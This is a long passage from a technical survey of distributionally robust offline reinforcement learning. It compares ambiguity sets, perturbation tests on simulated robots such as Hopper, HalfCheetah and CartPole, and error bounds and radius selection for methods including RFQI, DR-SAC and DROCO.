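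Panaganti and colleagues used both kinds of change in CartPole. They varied the size of the push, which takes the dynamics outside their ambiguity set. They also perturbed the actions to model actuator noise, which keeps the dynamics inside the set if the perturbation replaces actions with random ones. Being inside the set guarantees very little here, because the exact worst-case return at ρ = 0.5 is at most about 2.

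An ambiguity set describes a weak motor better if it lets the adversary alter the action. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) describes such action-robust problems as a special case of rectangular ones. If the adversary may multiply each torque by any factor between 0.8 and 1, the set includes a motor at 80% strength. The recorded robot's log can contain the relevant data, because that robot responds to a torque of 0.8a as the weakened robot would when the policy requests a. The log would have to cover these scaled-down torques as well as the ones the policy chooses.

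### One mass for every state

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément gives a quick check for rectangularity at the level of states: the same unknown parameter must not appear in the transitions out of two different states. The unknown mass of a battery pack fails this check because the same mass affects the transitions out of nearly every state.

An invented example shows how ignoring this can lead to the wrong choice. A brisk gait earns a reward of 10, but loses 4 at push-off if the robot is heavy or 4 on landing if it is light. A cautious gait earns 5 in either case. The brisk gait is better because it earns 6 whether the robot is heavy or light. But a rectangular adversary can make the robot heavy at push-off and light on landing, which lowers the brisk gait's reward to 2, so the robust policy is the cautious gait.

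The gap can be much wider than this. Grand-Clément describes a system with two states and a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same. The ambiguity set contains one dynamics that always leads to the first state, another that always leads to the second, and all mixtures of the two. With γ = 0.99, any single member of this set gives a return of at least about 50. An adversary who alternates between the two dynamics can make the state change at every step, so the return is 0.

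Grand-Clément also proves that letting an adversary choose each state's transitions afresh at every step has the same effect as making the set rectangular. An unchanging policy is then optimal, so the robot gains nothing by using its first few steps to find out how heavy it is. Zouitine and colleagues consider rectangularity reasonable in some applications but generally too conservative, because it lets a pendulum's mass and rod length change completely from one time step to the next.

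A harsh worst case does not always come from rectangularity. Hu and colleagues' mixture set is not rectangular, because it uses one arbitrary distribution for all state-action pairs, yet it leads to the same smaller discount factor. In a deterministic simulator, the total-variation worst case is harsh because every step may end in the fail state, and this would still be true if the adversary had to be consistent across state-action pairs.

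### Wasserstein sets

A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.0167 contains the body of mass 1.2 at every noise level, and it excludes a sudden collapse with probability 0.07 if the fail state is far away. These are good reasons to prefer it for physical changes. But it is still usually rectangular, and with the same radius everywhere, the adversary can slow a coasting body by 0.0167 at each step and cancel the whole push after six steps, even though extra mass has no effect on coasting. Making the radius proportional to the push would remove this particular excess, but it requires knowing how mass affects the motion.

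Offline learning with these sets is less developed than with total variation or KL sets, partly because the dual requires a search over states absent from the logged data. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves Wasserstein distance out of its framework, which needs distributions with finitely many outcomes, and notes that even computing the distance can be intractable when one distribution is continuous. The deep methods ROMI and MICRO only approximate the worst case over a Wasserstein set.

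*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) gives bounds on the amount of data needed for both Wasserstein and f-divergence sets. It puts the set around the distribution of the random disturbance that drives the system, and assumes that samples of that disturbance are available. In the sliding example, raising the mass to 1.2 is equivalent to subtracting 0.0167 from the disturbance for that push. However, a log records next states rather than disturbances, so engineers could recover the disturbances only if they knew the equations of motion well enough to predict each next state and subtract it from the recorded one.

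The radius also has to come from a source other than the first robot's log. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) constructs its ambiguity set without samples from the true distribution, by adding an adaptive feedback controller that comes with a certified Wasserstein set. The certificate requires that controller on the robot, so a log and a learned policy alone would not provide it.

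### Parametric and other coupled sets

The most direct approach is to define the ambiguity set by the physical parameters. Zouitine and colleagues write the dynamics as p_ψ, where ψ might contain the pendulum's mass and rod length, and limit how far ψ can move in one time step. With a limit of zero, the mass is fixed but unknown, and with a very large limit, the adversary can again choose ψ afresh at each step. If the policy can observe ψ, the robust update is a contraction and value iteration converges. If it can't, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. One of their algorithms therefore also gives the policy the previous state and action, from which it can partly infer ψ.

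They train online, in a simulator whose parameters the adversary controls. An offline learner works from a log, and a log recorded at mass 1 gives information about p_ψ at mass 1 but generally does not show how p_ψ changes with mass. The duals for total variation and KL avoid this problem only because distance from the nominal dynamics completely defines their sets. For a parametric set, someone has to supply a simulator or the equations of motion, and the log can only be used to calibrate them. The sliding body is an exception, since a heavier body responds to a push as the original body responds to a weaker push. A walking robot is more complicated, because adding weight to one link also changes how the other joints move.

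Non-rectangular sets also make computation harder. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute even one policy's worst-case return to a given accuracy for such sets in general. That result concerns sets with many linked parameters. If only the mass is unknown and a simulator is available, the engineers can run a policy at twenty masses and take the lowest return, although finding the best policy is still harder than evaluating one.

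Some forms of coupling remain tractable. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément build all the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors. The d-rectangular linear model uses the same idea and has offline guarantees. But the factors are next-state distributions, and nobody has shown that a change in mass corresponds to a small change in a few of them.

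*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) instead limits the number of steps at which the dynamics may deviate from the nominal ones. An algorithm can handle this by adding the number of deviations the adversary has left to the state. This suits a robot that occasionally slips on a wet patch. An added battery pack changes the dynamics at almost every step, so the limit would have to cover the whole walk, and the adversary could again choose a different deviation at each step.

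## Tests on simulated robots with altered physics

In a deterministic simulator, making the robot heavier moves its dynamics outside every useful total-variation or KL ball, so the theorems do not guarantee that a robust policy will cope with the extra weight, though it might. A perturbation test checks this directly by running the trained policy in a simulator whose physical settings differ from those used to collect the data.

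### How the tests work

Researchers train a policy by trial and error at the simulator's standard settings. They run it, usually with some random actions mixed in, and log about a million transitions. The robust and non-robust algorithms then learn from the same log. The researchers freeze each learned policy and test it while varying one number in the simulator, such as the stiffness of a joint. At each value, they average the total reward over a few dozen episodes.

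The changed physics parameter usually stays fixed throughout an episode, so the test measures a policy's return under one set of altered dynamics at a time, not its worst-case return. The total reward is also undiscounted, so reward lost late in an episode counts as much as reward lost early.

Panaganti and colleagues tested robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) on CartPole with a log of 100,000 transitions from a trained policy that took random actions 30% of the time. For Hopper, they made a "mixed" log of a million transitions, again with 30% random actions. They also used the standard D4RL "medium" logs for Hopper and HalfCheetah, each with a million transitions from a partially trained policy. Cui and colleagues tested DR-SAC on five tasks, using logs of a million transitions per task with random actions 30% or 50% of the time.

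*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DROCO, a method for a different situation, in which the learner has plenty of data from one robot and a little from another, and has to control the second.

| Study | Tasks with altered physics | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and colleagues | CartPole, Hopper, HalfCheetah | fitted Q-iteration (FQI) on the same log; some online methods |
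| Cui and colleagues | Pendulum, CartPole, LunarLander, Reacher, HalfCheetah | SAC on the same log; RFQI, FQI, DDPG and CQL on some tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | MountainCar, CartPole | the same learner without its penalty for changed dynamics |
| Qiao and colleagues | Hopper, HalfCheetah | two earlier methods for data from two robots |

All four groups ran these tests in simulators, not on physical robots.

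Panaganti et al. and Cui et al. both draw a band of half a standard deviation on either side of each average. This is fairly wide for showing the uncertainty in an average. Over 20 independent episodes, the standard error is about 0.22 standard deviations, so the band extends 2.2 standard errors each way. Over the 50 episodes Cui et al. used, it extends 3.5.

However, the bands probably leave out the variation between training runs. Panaganti and colleagues say in one place that they averaged over 20 seeded runs and in another that they averaged over 20 episodes, so each curve may come from a single trained policy. Retraining an offline method with a different random seed can change the result considerably. On one unaltered Hopper task, for example, DROCO's score averaged 89.3 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.6.

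### Mass, gravity and length

When Cui and colleagues changed the mass of Pendulum's rod by 120%, DR-SAC's average return was over 40% higher than SAC's. It was 35% higher when they changed the rod's length by 20%, and also clearly higher when they changed gravity by 40%.

Rewards in Pendulum are penalties (SAC scores about −150 on the unaltered pendulum), so a return "40% higher" presumably means a total penalty 40% smaller.

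The lead over SAC also depended on the generative model that supplies DR-SAC's next states. Cui and colleagues varied how many random numbers the model used to represent a next state, from 1 to 50, and tested the resulting policies on pendulums of different mass. DR-SAC reliably beat SAC with 5 to 20 numbers, a wide range for a task whose state has only three dimensions. Engineers would have to find the right range for a walking robot themselves.

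RFQI also kept more of its return than FQI when Panaganti and colleagues changed the length of CartPole's pole and when they changed gravity for Hopper. Neither group reports a test that changes a walking robot's mass, so the gravity test is the closest match to the battery pack. It is only a partial substitute because stronger gravity makes a robot harder to hold up, but extra mass also makes it harder to speed up and slow down.

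Zhang and colleagues tested their Q-learning method with two penalties differently. They ran each policy in 800 trials, drawing the physical settings for each trial at random from a fixed range around the standard values. The settings included the pole's length in CartPole, and gravity and engine force in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The logs came from a policy that acted at random. On average, the learner with both penalties did better than the one with only the penalty for scarce data.

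An average over random draws is less informative than a curve because it mixes many small changes with a few large ones. A policy could improve the average while still failing at the edge of the range. The learner's radius was also set equal to the width of the test range, an advantage the engineers would not have.

The same paper also tests the quantity that the theorems bound. Zhang and colleagues generated random decision problems with 20 to 50 states, few enough to compute each policy's worst-case return exactly. As the log grew from 1,000 to 20,000 transitions, the policy learned with both penalties approached the best possible worst-case return, while the policy with only the scarce-data penalty remained further from it. In a second experiment on such problems, either penalty alone was better than none, and both together were better still. This check isn't feasible for a walking robot,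 because its worst-case return is too hard to compute.

### Stiffness, damping and friction

Joint stiffness acts like a spring, pulling the joint back towards a resting angle. Damping resists movement in proportion to its speed, and friction loss resists it with a constant force. RFQI's largest published gains are in tests that change these settings.

Panaganti and colleagues added a spring to the foot joint of Hopper, whose joints have none at the standard settings. At a stiffness of 15, RFQI scored 3,200 and FQI about 1,400 when both were trained on the mixed log. When both were trained on the D4RL log and the joint damping changed by 30%, RFQI scored 3,000, almost the same as on the unaltered robot, while FQI scored only about 1,400. HalfCheetah's joints already have springs, and when their stiffness changed by more than 50%, RFQI stayed at about 5,500 while FQI dropped to 4,300.

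The gap is much wider for Hopper partly because the two tasks end episodes differently. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that hops well but falls halfway through loses all the remaining reward. A HalfCheetah episode doesn't end early, and a policy that copes badly with stiff joints just runs more slowly. A return that more than doubles on Hopper may therefore reflect a fairly small improvement in balance.

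In the same paper, Panaganti and colleagues report four cases in which RFQI and FQI did about equally well. The table lists them alongside the cases in which RFQI did better, counting the front and back joints together for stiffness and damping.

| Robot and log | RFQI ahead | RFQI and FQI about level |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, own log | push force, pole length, random actions | |
| Hopper, mixed log | foot stiffness, leg stiffness, actuator range, random actions | |
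| Hopper, D4RL log | gravity, damping, friction loss | actuator range, thigh stiffness |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL log | stiffness, back actuator range | damping, friction loss |

On the logs that Panaganti and colleagues recorded, RFQI was ahead of FQI for all seven changes. On the D4RL logs, which other researchers recorded, it was ahead for five of nine changes and not clearly behind for the other four. Its advantage was therefore less reliable than a reader would expect from the headline numbers alone.

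It is also hard to predict where the advantage will appear. RFQI had an advantage on Hopper with extra damping and with friction loss, but it had neither advantage on HalfCheetah. It also had an advantage when stiffness changed at Hopper's foot, but not when it changed at Hopper's thigh, though the thigh test used a different log.

Panaganti and colleagues suggest that some changes make the task very hard, especially if the log is not representative with respect to the changed parameter. This is plausible, because a robot with a stiff thigh may spend its time in postures that the log hardly contains, leaving both algorithms little to learn from. However, they did not test this explanation, which would also have to account for why the same Hopper log was representative enough for damping and friction. One could test it by adding varied data to the D4RL log and checking whether the ties disappear.

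Cui and colleagues varied the damping of HalfCheetah's back leg by up to 50%. DR-SAC's return stayed above 6,300, while SAC's kept falling and ended below 5,950, giving DR-SAC a lead of about 6%. When the stiffness of the front leg changed by 80%, the lead reached 10%. These gains are consistent but small, and a different random seed might produce a difference of the same size.

In their other damping test, on the Reacher arm, Cui and colleagues raised the damping from its normal value of 1 to as much as 7 and report that DR-SAC clearly beat SAC. The algorithms' bands overlapped so much that they were removed from the plot and the standard deviations were listed separately. At a damping of 6, the standard deviations were 1.82 for DR-SAC and 1.84 for SAC. With 50 independent episodes each, the two averages would need to differ by about 0.7 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, though a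 smaller difference would be enough if both policies faced the same targets. Cui and colleagues do not claim that DR-SAC beat CQL or RFQI in this test.

### Weaker motors and random actions

The most striking results came from LunarLander, where Cui and colleagues changed the power of the main and side engines together. At a 20% change, DR-SAC earned a reward of 240, while every other algorithm, including CQL and RFQI, earned less than 180. When they cut the power by 30%, DR-SAC's reward was 9.8 times SAC's.

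The 9.8-fold advantage over SAC with engines 30% weaker is less impressive than it sounds. DR-SAC earned 240 on the unaltered lander, and if it earned no more than that with the weaker engines, SAC's return was at most about 24. Returns in this task can be positive or negative, so a ratio can become arbitrarily large when the smaller return is close to zero. The result with engines 20% weaker is better evidence. DR-SAC lost almost nothing there, but RFQI earned only about 201 even on the unaltered lander, so the weaker engines account for only part of DR-SAC's lead over it.

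The comparison on CartPole is cleaner because Cui and colleagues trained every algorithm until it reached the maximum return of 500 on the unaltered task. They used a version with continuous forces and tested each policy by replacing some of its actions with random ones. DR-SAC did better than RFQI throughout, especially when fewer than half of the actions were random.

In the original CartPole test by Panaganti and colleagues, RFQI earned 75% more reward than FQI when each action had a 40% chance of being perturbed. It did about as well as soft-robust DQN, an online method that collects data from several altered versions of the task. RFQI had data from only the standard version, so this is one of its best results. On Hopper, the corresponding online method did so poorly that Panaganti and colleagues left it out of most of their figures. TD3, an ordinary online method, performed well on Hopper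 when the changes were small, but its performance fell more than RFQI's as they grew.

Random actions are a fairly easy test for policies trained on these logs, because the policy that recorded the CartPole data already acted randomly 30% of the time in one study and 50% in the other. The logs therefore contain many of the awkward positions into which a noisy motor would push the cart, and what happens next. A stiffer joint or a weaker engine is a less familiar change, because the log contains no transitions from the altered machine.

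A walking robot's actuator range limits the strongest command its motors accept. Narrowing the range cuts off the largest torques but leaves smaller ones unchanged, unlike wear that makes a motor deliver only 80% of every command. When Hopper's actuator range changed, RFQI outperformed FQI with the mixed log, but the two performed about the same with the D4RL log.

The mixed log came from a policy trained with a narrower range, from −0.85 to 0.85 instead of −1 to 1, so its behaviour was already suited to somewhat limited motors. RFQI and FQI both learned from this log, so the comparison is fair, but it is weaker evidence that RFQI can handle a limit not already reflected in the data. On the log from a policy trained with the full range, RFQI had no advantage. The two logs also differ in how many random actions they contain and how well the recording policy had learned, so it is unclear which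 difference mattered.

Cui and colleagues also added noise to the policies' observations. In CartPole, DR-SAC beat SAC and DDPG by over 75% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3. It also performed best of the algorithms on Reacher at every noise level, and on Pendulum under noise that occasionally took extreme values. Sensor noise does not change the robot's physics, and DR-SAC's ambiguity set was not designed for it. However, a policy that receives a wrong reading of the robot's posture will choose an action meant for a different posture, so the effect resembles a random disturbance of the action. The gains may also mean that DR-SAC learns a steadier policy in general, which would help against many kinds of disturbance.

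### Another group runs robust fitted Q-iteration

Cui and colleagues ran the RFQI developers' published code on logs they had recorded themselves. Their paper therefore provides an outside check on RFQI, though it also presents their rival method, DR-SAC, which they had an interest in promoting.

RFQI and FQI both did poorly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even with unaltered physics, so Cui and colleagues left RFQI out of both comparisons. RFQI worked on the unaltered CartPole and LunarLander, but when they added wind to LunarLander, it did worse than FQI, its non-robust version. A better radius might have helped RFQI, because they reused the one that suited DR-SAC and report no separate search. The two algorithms' radii measure different distances, so there is no reason to expect the same number to suit both.

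The failure on HalfCheetah is surprising because Panaganti and colleagues had reported returns of about 5,500 on the same robot. The main known difference is the training data. Panaganti and colleagues used D4RL data collected by a partially trained policy, while Cui and colleagues used data collected by a fully trained policy that took random actions 30% of the time.

Cui and colleagues' explanation is that BCQ keeps both RFQI and FQI close to the logged actions, which is a poor strategy when many of those actions are random. SAC has no such restriction and benefits from a log with a wide range of actions.

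This can't be the full explanation. The CartPole and mixed Hopper logs of Panaganti and colleagues also contained 30% random actions, and RFQI did well with both. In Cui and colleagues' CartPole log, half of the actions were random, and RFQI still reached the maximum return on the unaltered task. Random actions may do more harm on some robots than on others, or the algorithm's settings may not have suited the new logs. Cui and colleagues say that investigating this sensitivity was outside the scope of their paper.

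SAC, the algorithm DR-SAC builds on, is also sensitive to the log. Cui and colleagues recorded two Pendulum logs, one from a policy trained with SAC and one from a policy trained with TD3. Removing the separate value network from SAC made little difference with the first log. With the second, the average return without the value network fluctuated and never rose above −200, whereas the version with it quickly settled at about −150. They therefore kept the value network in DR-SAC. The pendulum's physics were unaltered in these tests, but the results suggest that a comparison of two robust methods can depend heavily on which policy recorded the data.

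### DROCO and data from two robots

The engineers might be able to log a few hours from the second robot after all. DROCO is meant for this setting, called cross-domain offline learning, in which the source robot has a large log and the target robot, which the policy will control, has a small one. Most earlier methods select or adjust the source data so that the policy suits the target. Qiao and colleagues point out that the target may change too, for example as its parts wear.

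The first experiment tested how fragile an existing method is. IGDF, which filters the source data, learned a policy from the target Hopper's full D4RL expert log and a million transitions from a source Hopper with restricted joint movement. Restricting the target Hopper's joints after training lowered the policy's score by 40.9% at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level. When IGDF had only a tenth of the target log, the losses were larger at every level.

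Qiao and colleagues think that a policy trained on a small log fits the dynamics in that log too closely. This suggests that too little data can make a policy more likely to fail when the dynamics change, which makes the effects of scarce data and changed dynamics harder to separate.

DROCO applies the ordinary value update to transitions from the target. For each source transition, it asks what the target robot would have done. An ensemble of models, trained on the small target log, predicts the next state for the same state and action. DROCO then subtracts

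β · ( value of the logged next state − lowest value among the predictions )

from the value of the logged next state. At β = 1, the result is simply the lowest predicted value. At a smaller β the update is less pessimistic. The penalty resembles the one in MICRO, but it applies to real transitions from another robot instead of imagined ones. DROCO also uses a loss that grows linearly for large errors instead of quadratically, so that a few bad value estimates do not dominate the training.

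The theory concerns a simpler version, which takes the lowest value within a fixed distance ε of each source robot's next state. If ε is large enough for these neighbourhoods to include every next state the target might reach, the learned value is a lower bound on the policy's return on the target. The bound still holds after a further change if the change is small enough to stay within the same neighbourhoods.

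In the earlier example of the sliding body, a push leaves a source body of mass 1.2 moving 0.0167 slower than a target of mass 1. This difference takes up more than half of the allowance ε = 0.03, leaving 0.0133 for changes in the target's next velocity. For this push, the guarantee therefore covers target masses from about 0.88 to 1.15.

The proof treats a limit on Wasserstein distance as a limit on how far each next state can move. This is correct if the altered robot is deterministic, as in MuJoCo, but not in general, for the same reason as in ROMI and MICRO. DROCO also has a more practical gap because it replaces the fixed distance with the spread of its ensemble. Models trained on the same small log may all be wrong in the same direction, and nothing ensures that their predictions spread far enough to include the effects of a worn joint. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble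 may not cover everything the target can do. Their bound on the resulting overestimate requires accurate models, which they consider hard to learn from so little data.

The perturbation tests compared DROCO on HalfCheetah with IGDF and with OTDF, which selects source data by a different criterion. The source data was an expert log from a robot with restricted joints. The tests restricted the target robot's joints, changed its body shape, or let an adversary shift each next state slightly towards the one with the lowest Q-value. The last test is the closest here to the theory's worst case, because the disturbance can differ at every step.

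Qiao and colleagues report mostly percentage losses, which can make a method that starts from a low score look better than it is. The table converts them into scores, where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Target robot | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Joints restricted, easy level | 54.4 | under 40 | under 24 |
| Body shape changed, easy level | 39.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
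| Adversary, strongest level | 41.9 | 21.0 | 7.6 |

OTDF did better than DROCO on the unaltered robot but worse after every change, which is the trade-off a robust method is supposed to offer. DROCO lost 19.3% of its score at the easy level of joint restriction and 37.9% under the strongest adversary. BOSA, which is not included in this comparison, scored 84.3 on the same unaltered robot, more than any of the three methods compared.

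DROCO lost 42.1% of its score under the easy change in body shape, more than twice as much as under the easy restriction of the joints. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the source log, which came from a robot with restricted joints and the usual body. DROCO performed best under a kind of change that its data already included, which is useful if engineers know what is likely to go wrong and can record a robot with that fault. The result is less encouraging for unforeseen faults, although DROCO still lost a smaller share of its score than the other two methods.

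The strength of DROCO's penalty, β, also needs tuning for each robot. In tests with medium-quality logs, the best β was 0.1 for Hopper and 1, the full correction, for the two-legged Walker2d.

### Comparisons with conservative methods

A policy may perform well under altered physics simply because it avoids unfamiliar actions. For example, if it avoids lunges because the log contains none, it may also stay in postures where slightly more friction does no harm. To attribute the result to the ambiguity set, researchers have to compare the robust method with one that is equally conservative about scarce data but doesn't optimize for worst-case dynamics.

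Several of the comparisons above come close to this. RFQI uses the same precautions against scarce data as FQI, and DR-SAC uses the same precautions as SAC, so these precautions alone probably do not explain the gains on Hopper and LunarLander.

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison with conservative Q-learning (CQL) by adding their penalty for changed dynamics to it. This raised the average return on CartPole at all three widths of the range, again over 800 randomly altered trials. Cui and colleagues tested CQL on LunarLander and Reacher, where DR-SAC beat it under weaker engines and noisy observations.

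Qiao and colleagues report CQL results only for unaltered robots. CQL scored 36.0 on the HalfCheetah task in the table, less than DROCO scored even after the body changed shape. But this CQL was a weak baseline because it learned from the merged source and target logs with no correction for the difference between the robots. Panaganti and colleagues did not include CQL, and on HalfCheetah Cui and colleagues compared DR-SAC only with SAC. None of these results therefore shows how a well-tuned CQL policy would do on a Hopper with a stiff foot or a HalfCheetah with altered damping.

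## How far the guarantees explain the test results

With Hopper's joint damping changed by 30%, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) earned more than twice the reward of its non-robust version. RFQI also has a theorem for large state spaces, and one way to test whether the theorem explains this result is to put the experiment's settings into it.

### The bound at the experiment's settings

Only one term in the error bound of Panaganti and colleagues depends on the amount of data:

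[16/(ρ(1 − γ)³)] · √( 18 · C · log(2|F||G|/δ) / N ).

The Hopper experiments used γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.5 and a million transitions. If C is 1 and the logarithm is 10, which are generous assumptions, the first factor is 32 million and the square root is 0.0134, so the term is about 430,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. Reducing the term to 10 would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ transitions, or nearly 600,000 years of recording at 100 control steps per second.

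Even a guarantee that the error is at most 10 would be uninformative. With a fail state and ρ = 0.5, no worst-case return exceeds about 2, so every policy is within about 2 of the best. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2, a tenth of that range, would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ transitions.

Both generous values make the bound look tighter than it is. If C were 1, no policy could visit any state-action pair more often than the logged data does. Visit frequencies add up to 1, so every policy would have to match the data exactly, which is impossible if policies choose different actions. At δ = 0.05, a logarithm of 10 allows only about 550 combinations of a Q-function and a cap. A Q-network for Hopper with layers of 400 and 300 units has about 127,000 weights. If every setting of the 32-bit weights in one Q-network and the dual network counts as a separate function, the logarithm rises to about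 2.9 million and the term to about 230 million.

The remaining two terms come from stopping early and from imperfect function classes. The first is negligible. The program moves its target networks 0.5% of the way towards the current networks at each of 500,000 updates, which is roughly equivalent to 2,500 full rounds, and after that many rounds the term is about 10⁻⁷. The second is more serious because it multiplies the approximation error by 10,000. To keep it below 1, the Q-networks would have to represent every robust update with a typical error below 0.00004. More data would not reduce this term.

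The 430,000 is so large mainly because of the cube of the effective horizon, which is 100³, or a million. But in a deterministic simulator, the exact robust update at this radius is an ordinary update with an effective horizon of about 2. If a proof could use 2 instead of 100 throughout and avoid the 1/ρ, the term would drop to about 1.7, with the logarithm still at 10. A term of 1.7 is still nearly useless on a scale of 2, but the drop suggests that the 430,000 comes more from the generality of the proof than from Hopper.

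### Why a loose bound does not predict failure

An upper bound has to cover the hardest problem that meets the assumptions, so the error on a particular problem can be far smaller. If no error can exceed 2, a bound of 430,000 holds for any policy, however good or bad, so neither RFQI's successes nor its ties with fitted Q-iteration (FQI) contradict it. The bound for FQI is also far above 2, at about 215,000 once the 1/ρ is dropped from the term, yet FQI learns to hop.

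The bound doesn't help with choosing a radius either. It falls from about 1.07 million at ρ = 0.2 to 360,000 at ρ = 0.6, but in the HalfCheetah grid search, ρ = 0.3 performed better than ρ = 0.6.

A tighter bound would still leave a gap, because the theorem and the tests concern different things.

| | RFQI's theorem | Tests of RFQI |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | discounted worst-case return | average total reward at chosen settings |
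| Dynamics | everything within the radius | one altered setting, usually outside any useful radius |
| Radius | fixed in advance | best of five values |
| Coverage | assumed for every policy | unmeasured |
| Fail state | assumed | a fall ends a Hopper episode, but HalfCheetah's never end early |
| Algorithm | exact fits to the whole log | neural networks, small batches, actions close to the log |
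| Comparison | the best robust policy | FQI on the same log |

The comparison in the last row matters most for explaining the gains. The theorem bounds how far RFQI falls below the best robust policy, but it does not bound how well FQI can do in the worst case, so even with unlimited data it would not imply that RFQI beats FQI.

The coverage requirement is more loosely connected to the test results. RFQI's advantage was more reliable on the logs with many random actions, as one would expect if coverage matters, but those logs also differed in other ways. Researchers could estimate coverage for one policy by running it in the unaltered simulator and training a classifier to distinguish its state-action pairs from the log's. The theorem requires coverage for all policies, which is impossible with continuous torques because a policy can always apply one exact torque in a given posture. That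 policy puts all its probability on a single point, to which a log with a smooth spread of torques assigns zero probability.

### How the studies chose the radius

Panaganti and colleagues tried five radii from 0.2 to 0.6 and reported results for the best. Cui and colleagues also ran a separate search for each task:

| Task | KL radii tried for DR-SAC | Radius chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | ten, from 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.5 |
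| CartPole | four, from 0.25 to 1.0 | 0.75 |
| LunarLander | four, from 0.25 to 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Reacher, HalfCheetah | three, from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |

For Pendulum, they chose the radius with the best overall robustness. Neither paper describes using a separate set of altered simulators to choose the radius, so the published curves may include the same changes that were used to choose it.

Such a search favours the robust method, because FQI and SAC have no radius to tune and get only one attempt. If five radii are equally good and each score is an average over 20 episodes, the best score will typically exceed the true average by about 0.26 standard deviations of a single episode's return, by luck alone. That is far too little to explain the gap between 3,000 and 1,400 on Hopper. But retraining a policy can change its score much more than testing it on new episodes does, so a lucky training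 run could account for much of DR-SAC's 6% lead on HalfCheetah.

RFQI had the opposite problem in the comparison with DR-SAC, because it had to use DR-SAC's KL radius as its total-variation radius on each task. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. On CartPole, a total-variation radius of 0.61 would have been enough to contain DR-SAC's whole ambiguity set, but RFQI had to use 0.75. On LunarLander, the same inequality gives 0.35, but RFQI had to use 0.25. RFQI's weak results there may be due as much to the choice of radius as to the algorithm.

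### Choosing a radius with only a log

The engineers cannot repeat these searches with only the first robot's log, because each search scores policies in simulators with altered physics. If they had such a simulator, they could train a policy directly on many masses. They could instead set aside part of the log and choose the radius whose policy has the highest estimated return on it. But this estimates the return on the recorded robot, where robustness usually lowers the return, so with accurate estimates and enough data the method would choose a radius of zero.

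A radius that is too small leaves the second robot unprotected, and one that is too large gives up reward for no benefit. With no way to score the candidates, the engineers would not know which mistake they had made. Shi and Chi treat the radius as fixed in advance and leave adaptive tuning to future work.

Data can set the part of the radius that accounts for estimation error. The tabular confidence sets, for example, shrink as records accumulate. Chenreddy and Delage do something similar for deep learning in ERSAC, whose adversary chooses Q-values instead of dynamics. The designer picks a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method makes an ellipsoid just large enough to contain that share of the sampled Q-vectors. If the samples are Gaussian, a formula gives the size. At 90% coverage, the squared radius, measured relative to the samples' spread, is 4.6 for CartPole's two actions and 7.8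 for LunarLander's four. On two small decision problems, covering 90% of the samples scored up to five points higher on a 100-point scale than covering all of them, probably because it left out extreme Q-networks.

The engineers need another source for the part of the radius that accounts for a different robot. They could weigh the battery pack, estimate how far the extra mass shifts the next state, and, if they know how noisy the motion is, convert that shift into a KL radius. A short log from the second robot would give a more direct measurement.

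### One configuration for four robots

Another option is to tune the method once, on a robot that has a simulator, and use the same settings on other robots. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this. In imitation learning, the learner has no rewards and tries to copy an expert's recorded actions. The paper's method, BE-DROIL, gives more weight to the parts of the record where the policy copies the expert badly. An adversary sets the weights, but it must keep the total divergence within a radius, and the reweighted visits must be consistent with the expert moving from state to state.

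The radius and the other settings were tuned on Ant, a four-legged robot, and used unchanged on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The main comparison method, distributionally robust behavioural cloning (DRBC), used a separate radius and learning rate for each robot. Each robot was tested under three kinds of altered physics, and each score was an average over 100 episodes.

BE-DROIL kept more of its reward than DRBC on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it did better when stiffness changed, but its reward fell more steeply than DRBC's when damping or friction rose. Agrawal and colleagues report that small adjustments to the radius and learning rate largely closed this gap in preliminary tests.

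One configuration worked well on two robots for which nobody had tuned it, which is encouraging for the engineers. The HalfCheetah results show that it can also fail, and a user without a simulator would not know in advance. The adjustments changed both the learning rate and the radius, so it is unclear which one was wrong. RFQI also had no advantage over FQI on HalfCheetah under changed damping and friction, but a badly chosen radius is a less likely explanation for that result because the radius came from a search on that robot.

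The theory behind BE-DROIL gives little guidance on how large to make the radius on visit frequencies. If the next-state distribution changes by at most ρ′ in total variation at every state-action pair, the expert's visit frequencies change by at most ρ′/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound reaches 1, the largest possible total-variation distance, when ρ′ is 0.01. For larger ρ′, the radius is in effect a setting to tune.

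### A game with a known worst case

The quantity that the theorems bound can be computed on a small enough problem, but not on a walking robot. Shi and Chi used a game in which a gambler with up to 50 dollars bets on coin flips and wins by reaching 50 dollars within 100 bets. The coin that produced the data came up heads 60% of the time, and the KL radius was 0.1.

They gave the learner between 100 and 5,000 samples for every combination of balance, bet and time step, and repeated the experiment ten times. As the samples increased, the gap to the best worst-case return shrank, both for their algorithm DRVI-LCB and for a version without its pessimism penalty. The theorem's bound falls as one over the square root of the sample size, so it should shrink by a factor of about 7 over this range. The paper doesn't fit a rate to the improvement, so the results confirm that the gap shrinks with more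 samples, but not that it shrinks at the predicted rate. Zhang and colleagues' tests on random decision problems support the same limited conclusion.

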